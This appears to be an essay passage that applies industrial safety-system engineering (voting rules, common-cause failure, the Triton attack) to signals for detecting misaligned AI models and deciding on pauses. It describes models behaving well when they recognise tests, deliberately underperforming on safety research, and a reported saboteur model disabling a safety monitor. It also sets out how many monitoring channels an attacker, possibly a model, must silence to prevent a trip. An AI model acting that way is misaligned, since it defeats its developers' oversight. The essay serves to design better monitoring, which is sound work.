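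Littlewood and Strigini reject some engineers' conclusion that nobody should put numbers on design faults. They argue that anyone who claims one set of practices gives better assurance than another is already making a claim about how often accidents will follow. For misalignment signals, measured rates of 40% or 90% are reasonable inputs to a voting calculation, but the very small miss rates that come from multiplying them are not evidence of the real miss rate.

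### A closed valve and a paused model

According to *IEC 61508 development*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, IEC 61508 is mainly concerned with functions that move a system into a safe state when a demand occurs. For the gas vessel, that state is a closed feed valve. Pausing AI work has no single equivalent safe state, because every kind of pause lets something continue.

| What the developer halts | What can continue |
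|---|---|
| One training run | Other runs, and use of earlier versions |
| Use of the model inside the company | Use by customers, or by anyone with a copy |
| Public access to the model | Use inside the company, and copies already outside it |
| All work on the most capable models | The same work at rival companies |

The pauses of 2026 stopped different things for this reason. The cost formula can include the difference by replacing A, the cost of missing a misaligned model, with s × A, where s is the share of the expected harm that a pause prevents. Suppose three signals each have a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and missing a misaligned model is 1,000 times as bad as pausing a harmless one. If a pause prevents all the harm, one vote is enough. If it prevents a quarter, the ratio falls to 250 and the developer should wait for two votes.

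If a pause mostly lets a less careful rival take the lead, s could be zero or negative, and no number of votes would justify pausing on these grounds. If rivals pause too, s rises. Estimating s therefore requires guessing what rivals will do, and better sensors cannot improve those guesses.

Plants do not always have a simple safe state either. Closing the outlet of a separator can let it overfill, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. IEC 61511 requires the designer to define the safe state for each safety function. An AI developer could also define one before any signal appears, such as a state in which the training run has stopped, no copy of the model can use software tools, and nobody can copy the files that contain the model without a second person's approval.

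Defining the state does not remove the danger. Once the feed valve closes, no more gas enters the vessel and staff can vent the vessel. A paused model is as misaligned as it was before, so the pause only gives people time to investigate. The developer needs a condition for restarting as well as one for stopping. The engineers' method still works with s as an extra term, but their numbers don't help estimate s.

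### When the thing measured can react

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas fitting a gauge does not change how gas behaves. Engineers would call test awareness a common cause of failure, and a simple calculation shows its effect.

Suppose half of all misaligned models recognise any test and behave well during it. If three independent test-based signals each detect 60% of the other half, together they would catch 47% of all misaligned models under a one-vote rule. Adding three more signals of the same kind would raise the total only to 50%. Adding instead one signal that monitors real use and works equally well on both groups would raise it to 67%, even if that signal alone caught only 38.8% of misaligned models.

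The engineers' advice to vary the channels therefore matters more here, and the channels need to differ in which tricks can fool them. The engineers' figures for shared failures do not transfer, because a transmitter's beta factor depends on equipment and maintenance and usually changes slowly, whereas test awareness can change from one version of a model to the next, so the share of misses that signals have in common has to be estimated again for every model.

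### When the cause of failure is deliberate

In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Controllers of this kind run three processors in parallel and take a 2oo3 vote, which protects against a broken processor. But all three run the same program, so anyone who can change it can affect all of them at once. Against such an attack, beta is in effect 1, and the three processors protect no better than one.

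Redundancy helped in an unintended way. Some controllers detected a mismatch in their own checks and went to their safe state, which shut down the plant and led its owner to investigate. A more careful intruder might not have caused the mismatch.

PFDavg also assumes that hidden failures and demands occur at unrelated times, so a function that is dead for 38 hours a year will probably be working when a demand comes. An attack breaks that assumption if the intruder disables the function and then creates the demand while it is dead.

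The counts behind M-out-of-N voting rules still apply to an intruder, who has to silence N − M + 1 channels to prevent a trip or fake M votes to force one.

| Rule | Channels to silence to prevent a trip | Channels to fake to force a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3oo3 | 1 | 3 |

These counts measure protection only if an attacker must defeat each channel separately. If one administrator's account controls all three, the count in every row is one. For an AI developer, the attacker could be an outsider, such as a rival who might want to force a pause, or one of its own models, like the saboteur model that disabled a safety monitor in Anthropic's audit. A developer whose models write and maintain its monitoring software should ask how many of its signals one model could reach, which the engineers' rates don't show.

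The industrial standards now address attacks, though unevenly. Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system. According to the IEC's summary of Part 1, the coming third edition of IEC 61508 limits binding requirements on malicious action to the hazard and risk analysis, and refers designers to IEC 62443, a separate series on industrial security. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft also requires designers to take measures in all relevant phases of the system's life if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk. In a message about an earlier draft, the German committee chair described cybersecurity as "essentially completely left out".

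### When nobody learns the truth

If the pressure in the vessel rises and the function does not act, either the vessel bursts or another safeguard prevents this, and staff can then find out which transmitters had failed. Even the hidden failure at Salem was discovered within days. A misaligned model may never do anything that clearly shows it is misaligned. It might, for example, do slightly worse safety research than it could, or wait for an opportunity that never comes.

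A developer cannot calculate the rate of false alarms or missed misalignment from experience without confirming which models were misaligned. Suppose investigators examine 100 flags, confirm 10, clear 30 and cannot resolve the other 60. The share of correct flags could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Missed cases are even harder to count, because nobody investigates models that weren't flagged.

Real demands on a shutdown function may be decades apart too, but proof tests supply some of the missing evidence. Testing with planted misalignment is a weaker substitute, because nobody has a complete list of the forms misalignment can take.

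Statistics can partly substitute for knowing which models were misaligned. Three signals can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. If the signals are independent, a developer can in principle use these numbers to estimate all seven unknowns: the share of misaligned models, three detection rates and three false-alarm rates. A fourth signal gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to test for dependence.

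The method needs many reviewed models, probably thousands if misalignment is rare. It also fails in the most dangerous case, because misaligned models that evade every signal produce the same pattern as harmless ones, so the calculation counts them as harmless.

Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 proposal suits this situation better than a single rate. They proposed attaching a degree of confidence to every reliability claim, because doubts about the evidence never disappear. A developer might say it is 70% confident that its signals catch at least half of misaligned models. Outsiders could then challenge either figure or the evidence for it.

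Developers can also depend less on the unknown rates. In *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on aircraft computers, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design a system so that they can analyse its reliability. For a pause, this is another reason to let a single vote trigger only minor, reversible responses, such as withdrawing a model's access to tools, because the developer then does not need to know the false-alarm rate precisely.
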